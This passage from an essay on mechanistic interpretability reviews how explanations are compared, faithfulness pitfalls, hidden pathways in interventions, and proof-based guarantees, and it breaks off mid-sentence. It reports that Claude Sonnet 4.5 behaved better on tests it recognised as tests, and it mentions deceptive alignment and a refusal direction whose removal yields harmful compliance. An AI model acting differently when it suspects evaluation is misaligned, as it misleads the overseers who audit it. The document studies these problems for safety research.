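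One objection is that such sections could become boilerplate. Lin and Liu suggest that reviewers should insist on substantive assumptions. Another objection is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They reply that a paper that makes no causal claim has nothing to disclose. This is consistent, but it lets researchers avoid disclosure by using a weaker verb and leaving readers to draw the causal conclusion.

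### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

Readers can learn from disclosure what a class of explanations depends on, but not whether two explanations belong to it. Sun and Toneva determine this with their definition of equivalence, which requires two explanations to have the same implementations. An implementation is any network that an explanation describes accurately enough.

Two explanations are not equivalent just because one network implements both. Given any two networks with the same outputs, someone could build a third that runs both and averages their answers. The explanations of the first two would both be true of the third, however different they are. Sun and Toneva also prove that the level of detail must be fixed in advance. If it can be chosen freely, any two networks that give the same answers become equivalent, because "takes the input and returns the right answer"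 describes both.

Their method, Congruity, estimates whether two models share a mechanism without first working out what it is:

1. Make two variants of each model by altering parts that have no effect on the behaviour. The variants should keep the original's mechanism.
2. Measure how far apart any two variants are, by how badly a linear map converts the activations of one into those of the other, in whichever direction works less well.
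3. Take a variant of model 1. Add a point if it is at least as close to the other variant of model 1 as to a variant of model 2. Then do the same starting from model 2.
4. After n rounds with s points in total, Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the models share a mechanism, their variants should be thoroughly mixed. Each comparison is like a coin toss, so s is about n and the score is close to 1. If the mechanisms differ, variants of the same model should always be closer to each other, which gives 2n points and a score of 0. With 16 points after 10 rounds, the score is 1 − |1.6 − 1| = 0.4.

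However, a high score does not guarantee a match. Suppose the variants of model 1 are nearly identical, while those of model 2 lie 10 units from model 1's and 14 units from each other. Every comparison that starts from model 1 adds a point, and none that starts from model 2 does. The total is n, which gives a perfect score of 1 even though no variant of one model is near any variant of the other. Reporting the two halves of the total separately would show the problem.

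Sun and Toneva applied a measure called congruity to their six methods for recognising rearrangements of 1 to 10. One method sorts the numbers and checks that the gaps between neighbours are all equal. Another sorts them and checks that odd and even numbers alternate. One of the counting methods replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and looks for repeats. As described, the methods do not agree on every input, since ten 3s would pass the equal-gaps check.

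They wrote each method in RASP, a programming language whose programs can be turned into transformers, and trained 100 variants of each. The variants had two to six layers and very different widths, but their training made them respond to swapped activations as the original program would. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Networks that used the same method scored high.

The test on real language models used IOI. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit for the task, while Pythia models of many sizes share another. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the activations of the heads outside its circuit with those from a sentence in which the two names were swapped. The average score was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. They conclude that a researcher could study IOI in Pythia-160M and apply the result to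 Pythia-2.8B.

The agreement with earlier work is encouraging, but models in one family also share a design and much of their training, which might make their activations similar whatever algorithm they run. A better test would use two models from one family that solve a task differently. Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium also had an unexpectedly high score despite coming from different families, as did Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

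Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. Comparing GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction with its handling of a part-of-speech task, in which it labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, gave a score of 0.48 across all tokens. The score was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, as expected, because predicting these depends more on syntax. But the sorting methods averaged only 0.43, even though they have much more in common than those two tasks do.

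Congruity also requires knowing in advance which parts of a model are irrelevant. Sun and Toneva answer that this is easier than finding a circuit, since a researcher only has to identify individual components whose removal makes no difference. But parts that are harmless to remove one at a time can matter together, as Chen and colleagues found with three edges in GPT-2. A variant that alters many individually unimportant parts may therefore have lost the mechanism it was meant to preserve, so researchers should at least check the effect of the combined change.

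### Close enough is not the same as equal

Sun and Toneva formally define two explanations as approximately equivalent if every implementation of one lies within a distance ε of some implementation of the other. Real networks need some such margin, but it creates a logical problem.

Suppose three circuits have faithfulness scores of 80%, 87% and 94%, and circuits count as equivalent if their scores are within 10 points of each other. The 87% circuit is then equivalent to both of the others, but those two are 14 points apart, so they are not equivalent to each other. An equivalence relation has to be transitive, which means that if A is equivalent to B and B is equivalent to C, then A must be equivalent to C. "Within 10 points" is not transitive, so it does not sort explanations into separate classes.

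Errors also add up when one explanation approximates another. Sun and Toneva prove that if one explanation matches a circuit to within η, and a simpler explanation matches the first to within η, the simpler one is only guaranteed to match the circuit to within 2η. Similarly, in statistical tests, A can differ significantly from C even when neither A and B nor B and C differ significantly.

Rounding the scores would restore true classes. If scores from 80% up to 90% form one class and those from 90% up to 100% form another, every circuit belongs to exactly one. But the boundaries mean very little, because circuits scoring 89.9% and 90.1% fall into different classes while circuits scoring 80% and 89.9% share one.

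It is usually better to compare every candidate with one fixed reference, such as the full model's behaviour. "All circuits within 10 points of the reference" is a good set, though not an equivalence class. Its members can differ by up to 20 points, so a researcher who relies on the set needs to know that a 20-point difference would not matter. Most of what researchers call equivalence classes in real networks are sets of this kind.

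### When every remaining explanation agrees

A practical objection is that nobody can identify the mechanism of a large model, or even list the alternatives. Finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable in general. Joshi and colleagues themselves call counterfactual guarantees "exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice". If nobody can list the full class of explanations, asking researchers to name it may seem pointless.

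On this view, a decision may not require a single explanation. If the same action is best under every remaining explanation, the researcher can take it without knowing which explanation is right. The occurs-once rule and the subject rule for IOI give the same answer on every sentence from the original templates, so someone who will only use such sentences doesn't have to choose between them. The choice matters for sentences that mention both names twice.

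Disagreement between explanations is also useful, because it shows which experiment to run next. The two XOR formulas implied opposite repairs to the faulty network, so measuring the steps where they differ would help the repair more than another thousand tests of healthy outputs. A researcher can ignore any remaining ambiguity that doesn't affect the decision.

This reply is sound, but it needs more than agreement among the explanations found so far. Twenty circuits from one search method are a tiny and biased sample of the possible circuits, and they may agree because the method favours certain kinds of circuit. Agreement would be more convincing if it held across different search methods and survived searches designed to find a conflicting explanation.

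C also cannot contain every explanation that fits the data. For any untested input, someone could propose an explanation that matches every result so far but makes an exception for that input. If C included such explanations, its members would never all make the same prediction about a new case. Excluding them requires an assumption, such as that the mechanism treats similar inputs alike or that a linear map can find its variables. The decision is then only as safe as that assumption, which is the best argument for the disclosure that Lin and Liu want.

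Some researchers would rather judge explanations by how well they help to predict and control a model than identify the class of explanations that the evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in use.

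## The view that prediction and control are enough

A pragmatist treats an explanation of a model as a tool for predicting and controlling it. If two circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) serve both purposes equally well, a researcher can use whichever is more convenient without having to decide which is correct.

This view draws on two ideas from the philosophy of science. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that a good theory only has to be right about what people can observe, and that an explanation answers a question someone asks for a particular purpose. James Woodward argued in 2003 that a causal explanation shows how an outcome would change if someone intervened on its causes. Woodward's account limits which explanations a pragmatist can accept together. If two circuits agree on every output but predict different results when an attention head is removed, they compete, because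 at most one of them is right about the removal.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply this thinking to how researchers divide a network into parts. An SAE may find one broad feature or several narrower ones, depending on its settings. This is a problem if the network has one correct list of features. Williams and colleagues doubt that it does, and would judge each list by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

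### Research built around proxy tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, sets out a research programme along these lines. Attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks had disappointed the team. It now starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and picks a proxy task, a measurable test on current models that should track progress towards that goal. It then tries the simplest methods first.

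The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector for this awareness, a direction they could subtract from the model's activations. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a full account of how the model recognises a test to do this. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

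The rise to 8% shows that the vector can control the model. It may not show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, because disturbing a model's activations can have side effects, and these could have caused the rise. The Google DeepMind team calls ruling them out a core difficulty.

The team also draws on its own work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For much of 2024 it tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately with few features, without knowing what a given improvement would make possible. Proxy tasks were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built on SAE features to perform better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. But SAEs were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

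A proxy task can also test understanding. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Researchers can also test a claim about a mechanism by checking what it predicts. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests.

One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected in a comment that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, so asking researchers to show in advance that their work will be useful may discourage important science. Another replied that most progress comes in small steps. Their disagreement is about how to choose research projects and doesn't settle whether an explanation that works is good enough.

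### A direction that should not work

Two years earlier, Nanda had helped to show that control can mislead researchers about a mechanism. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patching along a direction, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies in that direction. For a direction v of length 1, patching from activations h′ into activations h gives

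h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden neurons with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first neuron varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. The third carries x to the output.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5. Patching the third neuron changes (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as expected. Now we patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead, which mixes the first two neurons. The two runs differ by 4/√2 in this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

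The output is again 5, although the third neuron still holds 1. The difference between the inputs came from a neuron that does not affect the output, and it reached the output through a normally silent neuron. Makelov and colleagues call the route through the silent neuron a dormant pathway. They call the result an interpretability illusion because a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network uses this direction to copy numbers.

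Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, where the model has to keep track of whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer as a proposed algorithm predicts. They applied DAS to an MLP that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant for the task, and to the residual stream after the same layer.

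| What was patched | Reduction in logit gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name was ahead on average. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the right name's lead, but patching one direction inside it reduced the lead by almost half. Most of this reduction depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, as in the toy network. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect when the corresponding part was removed.

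Another reading is that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out but think it unlikely, partly because they found similar directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. Their argument also implies that such a direction should exist in almost any MLP that sits between two communicating parts of a circuit, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task.

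### Was it an illusion?

The researchers who developed DAS rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They judge a proposed algorithm by how well interventions based on it control the model's answers. By that standard the MLP direction had failed, since it flipped only 4.2% of answers, so in their view there was no success to mislead anyone. When they repeated the experiment, they got about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream.

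They also criticised the use of the logit gap, because a patch that lowers the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the gap without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that such partial effects matter because circuits often spread a signal over several components. Three components that each remove half the gap, for example, would together flip the answer.

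Makelov and colleagues had a stronger result for factual recall. They could make a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by patching one direction, and the effect disappeared when they removed the part of that direction that later weights ignore. But they trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to produce the other fact's answer, so its success is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts in general.

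In their reply, Wu and colleagues examine the test for an illusion, which removes the ignored part of a direction and checks whether the patch still works. They applied it to the third neuron of the toy network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. This leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the faithful direction fails the test.

This result depends on leaving the remaining vector short. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, which Wu and colleagues say would make the faithful direction look even worse. In the toy network it does the opposite:

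| Direction | Full patch | Ignored part removed | Ignored part removed, then rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third neuron | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Mixture of the first two | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The faithful direction does worse than the suspect one without rescaling, but both pass once they are rescaled. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot identify the faithful direction here, but their claim about rescaling is wrong. The network has only one output, so any direction that affects it at all transmits the whole change once rescaled. GPT-2's MLP writes 768 numbers to the residual stream, so directions are more likely to be distinguishable by the test there.

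Makelov and colleagues also concede that the labels in the toy network are artificial. If we rotate its coordinates, the suspect direction takes over the role of the third neuron. They argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as heads and MLPs, which seem to do different jobs. Their claim of an illusion therefore assumes that a model's components are the right units for an explanation.

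Much of the dispute arises because the two groups were asking different questions. Makelov and colleagues asked how the model does the task when nobody interferes, while Wu and colleagues asked what interventions reveal about the structure of its representations. Wu and colleagues would have counted a well-supported dormant pathway as an interesting discovery. Someone who only wants the toy network to output 5 has no reason to object to either patch, but only the patch on the third neuron is evidence of how the network normally copies a number.

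### Planting hidden pathways

Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the reply, later helped to develop this distinction. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention often produce activations unlike any the model has in normal use. They call the difference harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. The label also depends on the claim a researcher wants to make.

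A hidden pathway can matter even to someone who only wants control. In one of their toy networks, a patch changes the answer from B to A as intended, but it also partly activates a neuron that contributes to answer C. A signal of 0.8 from elsewhere in the input would normally be too weak to produce C, but after the patch it is enough. A researcher who tested the patch only on inputs without that signal would think it safe.

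Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often interventions rely on hidden pathways by adding such pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They designed the pathways to stay inactive on every prompt in the test set, so the models' normal behaviour on these prompts didn't change. Switching a pathway off showed whether an intervention had relied on it.

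One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen trained DAS directions on models that contained the planted pathways. For the three kinds of pathway that were easiest to detect, the pathways supplied more than half of the decision in 81% to 100% of successful patches. Measuring how far a patch had moved the activations from normal ones did not help identify these patches, because on this task they tended to be closer to normal activations than the others.

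Adding a penalty for unusual activity in later layers worked better, at least in GPT-2. On the same task, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied mainly on these pathways from nearly all to under 5%, but it also lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. A pragmatist who looked only at the success rate would choose the direction trained without the penalty, even though it depends on pathways that the original GPT-2 doesn't have.

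These experiments show that a search will often use a hidden pathway if one is available, but not how many ordinary models contain one. In unmodified models, Liu and Chen held the neurons after the patch within their normal ranges and measured how much of the decision disappeared. At most 0.8% of successful standard patches relied heavily on out-of-range activity. However, when planted pathways kept each neuron within its normal range and only the combination was unusual, the same check caught at most 2.6% of the successes that depended on them. The low figure for ordinary models is therefore reassuring only about pathways that push individual neurons out of range.

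### Dead salmons

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made a great many comparisons without correcting for those that would look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, revised 2026) uses the term "dead salmon" for an explanation that a method finds in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, such as a network with random weights.

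The paper takes the pragmatist's side but asks for stricter standards. It treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in that answers questions about the network. A researcher has to specify:

- μ, the questions the explanation should answer and how much each one counts
- 𝓔, the class of admissible explanations, such as all possible circuits
- D, a measure of how wrong an answer is

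The error of an explanation e is then its average over the questions q:

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

If the questions are activation swaps and each wrong prediction counts as 1, interchange-intervention accuracy is 1 − L(e). The network does not determine which questions to ask, but once a researcher has fixed all three choices, which explanations have the lowest error is a matter of fact. If researchers state their choices, this answers the worry that pragmatism lets them accept any explanation they like.

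Interpretability can then go wrong in four ways:

- **Estimation error.** The result is due to chance, or changes with the random seed or the data sample.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best admissible explanation answers the questions badly.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations answer them equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** For example, a probe can read a concept from the activations, and the researcher reports that the network computes it.

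The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest of these problems and traces it to two sources. The first is underspecification, where the evidence fits too many admissible explanations. This mainly affects probes and SAEs, and the remedy is to narrow the class of admissible explanations, for instance by limiting a probe's capacity. The second is overdetermination, where the network itself has several sufficient pathways. This mainly affects ablation and circuit searches, and the remedy is to ask more searching questions.

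A network might copy a bit X to two places, A and B, and output A OR B. If we set everything outside a circuit to 0, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all give the right output. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves {A} and {B} tied. If we then set A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but circuit {B} doesn't contain A and still outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. In a large model, researchers usually don't know which interventions would separate the pathways like this.

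Other failures are easier to check for. The paper recommends running the same method on randomised copies of the network and computing

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

Twenty copies are enough for p to fall just below 0.05, if none of them matches the trained network.

The paper's experiments used 100 random copies and three kinds of probe. In BERT, an older language model, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, the test could distinguish them only at the middle layers. Much of this information is already present in the numbers that represent each word at the input, and it remains after passing through random layers.

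The third probe predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M. This time the authors randomised the layers but kept the trained word representations, which already accounted for about 45% of the variation. After the random layers, the figure fell to about 38%, while the last trained layers did clearly better. The comparison separates what the layers add from what the input already provides. It doesn't show which of several rival explanations of the trained model is right, since all of them may beat the random copies.

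The paper applies the same standard to practical success, since a benchmark of usefulness can also produce spurious findings without such a comparison. For the Sonnet 4.5 audit, a suitable comparison would be steering with random directions of the same strength. If random directions raised misaligned behaviour as much, the 8% would be weak evidence about awareness of being tested.

### Does success carry over?

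The main objection to pragmatism, which Joshi and colleagues raised, is that an explanation can pass a proxy task and still fail in use. The Google DeepMind team itself gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the team's approach, warns that the harder researchers optimise a proxy, the more likely it is to drift from the goal.

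The team's answer is to keep looking for ways the proxy could fail, test on different data, and replace the proxy when it stops tracking the goal. Pragmatists can add that realists have the same problem, because their evidence for a mechanism also comes from a limited set of tests. An appealing story about a model's internals doesn't guarantee success either, as the SAE classifiers showed. If two explanations would lead to different results in a later case that matters, they don't predict and control equally well, so pragmatists already have a reason to find out which is better.

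This reply is good where researchers can test the later cases, but weaker for future models and situations that nobody can reproduce, where "equally well" includes results that nobody has. Researchers need a reason to expect a tool to keep working, and knowing how it works now can provide one. In small networks trained on artificial data, Grant and colleagues found that directions whose patches moved activations further from their normal distribution tended to transfer less well to new cases. This is only a correlation in a simple setting, but it gives pragmatists a practical reason to care whether a tool works through the model's usual pathway or a dormant one.

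## Trust: what an explanation says about inputs nobody has tested

People who deploy a model rely on it for inputs nobody has tried. Two explanations can predict the same output on every test and still predict different outputs for an untested input. For example, the functions f(x) = 0 and g(x) = sin πx are equal at every whole number, so no amount of testing on whole numbers can distinguish them, yet at x = ½, f gives 0 and g gives 1.

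Srinivas's *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* describes a similar problem in neural networks. Two models can agree on infinitely many inputs while their gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, differ widely. Srinivas proposes training models to be smooth, so that fewer functions fit the same results. For example, if tests showed that a function was 0 at every whole number, and we knew that its slope was always between −1 and 1, it could not rise above ½ anywhere. That limit depends on knowing something about the function besides the test results, which is the kind of knowledge a mechanistic explanation is meant to supply.

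### What testing gives on its own

Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests chosen at random from the inputs it will receive in use. If its failure rate is p, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)^3000. For p = 0.1% this is just under 5%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A service that handles a million requests a day could still fail on 1,000 of them. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures.

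This limit holds whichever explanation of the model is right, but only for inputs of the same kind as those tested. If all the tests were in English, they put no limit on failures in French. Test inputs also differ in kind from real ones if the model can tell them apart. Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to have the goals its developers want.

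A mechanistic explanation can help by showing which inputs to try next. For example, the occurs-once rule for IOI gave researchers a reason to try sentences in which both names appear twice, and GPT-2 did much worse on those. The explanation was useful even though it didn't fully fit the results.

An explanation can also justify extending a result to untested inputs. If the model handles a new input by the same mechanism, and that mechanism gives the right answer there, the output will be right. Both conditions need evidence, and a high faithfulness score is weak evidence that the model will use the same mechanism on the new input.

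### Circuits that fail on ordinary sentences

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. One was the IOI circuit. Another completes the documentation of a Python function, and the third continues "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year. They ran each circuit on 1,000 inputs, combining each input with 1,000 others that supplied the activations outside the circuit. They then compared the probabilities that the circuit and the full model gave to every possible next token, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when the two match.

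For IOI, the average divergence was 5.15 and the worst was 14.64. If the full model were certain of one word, a divergence of 5.15 would mean the circuit gave that word a probability of about 0.6%. The sentences with the highest divergence often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. The circuit for years did much better, and even in its ten worst cases its top answer matched the model's.

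These figures are partly due to a demanding test. The IOI circuit was meant to explain the gap between the model's scores for two names, while the KL divergence covers every possible next word. The replacement activations also came from sentences about other objects and places, which the original dataset had not allowed. The replacements themselves caused some of the failures. In seven of the ten worst cases for the Python circuit, they came from the same function, which had a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the real prompt didn't contain it.

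The romantic sentences still show how an average can hide a failure. Chen and colleagues state that a circuit that is faithful to within some margin on a set of prompts is faithful to within the same margin on any subset of them. This is true only if the margin applies to every prompt rather than to the average. The IOI sentences used only eight objects. A circuit that was perfect for seven of them and always wrong for the eighth would score 87.5% overall.

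Averages can also hide several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to IOI sentences or changing them from active to passive. They searched for a circuit on each variant and tested it on related variants. In the task they call entity binding, the model reads which item is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and then has to name the item in one of the boxes. The table counts pairs of variants across three models:

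| Task | Circuits transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues counted any shortfall larger than their measurement noise as a failure, so some failures were smaller than this one. The models could do these tasks reasonably well, but the explanation did not carry over to the new variant, so someone who used it to predict a model's behaviour there would have been wrong.

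Searching on a broader dataset doesn't solve this. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition with entity binding, they found one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Circuits for either task alone scored close to zero on the other, and 98% of the mixed circuit's edges appeared in at least one of them. The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of two mechanisms, which couldn't be seen from its high scores. A third kind of input might need a mechanism that this circuit lacks.

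The circuit with the highest faithfulness score does not always best reproduce the model's behaviour on new prompts. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on 100 unseen prompts. The circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduced the model's behaviour less well in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on which of four search methods had found the circuits. They attribute this partly to the replaced activations, which change the inputs to the circuit's own components. Restoring certain signals from the intact model reversed 96 of the 100 wrong rankings they selected.

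The type of replacement made a large difference. Among randomly edited versions of the years circuit, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros. But Geng and colleagues also used activations from other prompts to test behaviour on the unseen prompts, which puts the zeros at a disadvantage in this comparison. Their results show that different ways of isolating a circuit can favour different circuits, but not which circuit best describes the undamaged model.

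Some tools can now test whether a circuit found on one task transfers to a related one. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a package for finding and testing circuits, can measure the circuit's faithfulness on the second task without a new search.

### The same rhythm from different crabs

Biologists have found a similar problem in the crab *Cancer borealis*. A few neurons in its stomatogastric nervous system, which controls the stomach, produce a steady three-part rhythm. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) reports that properties of these neurons, such as how strongly they conduct a particular current, vary two- to sixfold between animals. At 11 °C, the usual laboratory temperature, all the animals look normal, and the rhythm keeps its pattern from 7 to 23 °C. At higher temperatures it breaks down, in a different way in each animal.

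Computer models behave similarly. In *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, Alonso and Marder (2020) built 36 models of the circuit that all kept the rhythm from 10 to 25 °C. The currents that sustained the rhythm changed with temperature, so removing one could have different effects in warm and cold conditions. Models that compensated for temperature in different ways also failed in different ways. In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) chose settings that gave nearly the same frequency between 10 and 11 °C, then used high temperatures to reveal their differences.

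The average of such a group may not behave like its members. In a study that Marder describes, 164 model neurons each fired once per burst, but one built from their average properties fired three times.

The differences between crabs hardly matter across a wide range of temperatures, but they do under stress, and recordings at 11 °C don't show which animal will fail first. A language model's training data may similarly define a range of inputs on which different mechanisms all work. Temperature is easy to measure, but researchers have no comparable scale for how far a new prompt lies outside that range.

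### Proofs that work with any explanation

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has run. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) built such proofs from a mechanistic explanation. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has a single attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. When a number goes up by 1, the attention it receives grows by a factor of about 3.4.

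Running a model on all 16.8 million possible lists gives its exact accuracy, but this approach quickly becomes impossible for larger models. The explanation allows a shortcut:

1. Check only lists with at most three different numbers. Because attention averages over the list, a model that is right on 5, 9, 5, 7 and 2, 9, 2, 7, and on the other simple lists made from these numbers, must also be right on 5, 9, 2, 7.
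2. Assume the worst order for each list instead of checking every order. Order has little effect in these models, so this costs little accuracy.
3. For a still shorter proof, simplify the parts that the explanation covers, and assume that whatever the simplification leaves out does as much damage as it can.

The guarantee is the share of lists on which the model must still be right. These are averages over the 151 models:

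| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| A shorter proof with a cruder account of attention | 2 million | 31.6% |

Formally, a program C reads a model's weights and returns a number. A separate argument shows that for every possible model M,

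C(M) ≤ true accuracy of M

A poor explanation therefore makes the guarantee lower, not false. The explanation doesn't have to be unique either. If two incompatible explanations give guarantees of 70% and 95%, both are valid and the researcher can use the higher one.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used this method to compare rival explanations of networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. For each explanation, they built an idealised network that followed it exactly. If the idealised network scores the right answer 5 units above the next-best answer, and the real network's margin can differ from this by at most 3 units, then the real network must also favour the right answer, by at least 2 units.

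The explanation by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. An earlier explanation could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of the 100. Interventions had separated the two explanations less clearly. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated the earlier study's interventions on a network that its explanation could not fit, the results still pointed in the direction that had seemed to support that explanation.

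A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because a better proof might derive a stronger guarantee from it. But a failed proof can reveal a gap in the explanation. Many of the networks with poor guarantees turned out not to follow Wu, Jaburi and colleagues' own explanation, although these networks had properties that both earlier studies described. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading any causal explanation this way, taking a tighter guarantee as a sign of accuracy and a shorter proof as a sign of simplicity.

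The main obstacle is scale, because worst-case errors grow from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a limit of the form

ε_l ≤ K_l ε_(l−1) + t_l

Here ε_l is the largest possible error after layer l, K_l is the most that the layer can magnify a difference, and t_l is the error that the layer adds. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.01 of its own, the limit after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times what one layer adds. The actual errors may mostly cancel, but we can't assume that in a proof without a reason. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in a one-layer model. When they approximated three of its matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

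People also had to write the early proofs by hand for each task. The 2026 paper describes how to produce them automatically from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes several layers with one list of features. In experiments on a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gave informative limits for single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

A proof of this kind also needs a formal definition of success and of the inputs it covers. "The largest of four numbers" is easy to define, but nobody has a comparable definition of "does no harm" for a chatbot.

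### Certified circuits

A more modest guarantee covers only inputs close to known ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verification software to circuits in small image classifiers. They joined each network to a copy of its circuit, gave both the same image, and used the software to prove that the two outputs stay close for every change to the image within set limits. Circuits that had passed ordinary tests on sampled images had this property in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits found with the verifier always had it and were only slightly larger, but each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find instead of less than a second.

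The certificate shows that the circuit and the network agree, but not that either classifies the image correctly. It also doesn't show that the circuit is unique. In a toy example by Hadad and colleagues, a network always returns its second input, x₂. One circuit inside it copies x₂ directly, and another computes x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂), which is also x₂. The circuits have no parts in common, but both match the network on every possible input, so either is enough for predicting the undamaged network's output.

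### A harmless mechanism, or no harmful one?

Suppose a model decides whether to pay invoices. Researchers find a circuit that approves an invoice when it matches an order. The circuit reproduces all 3,000 test decisions, and the model approves nothing when they remove it. They have found a harmless mechanism, but the model might really follow this rule:

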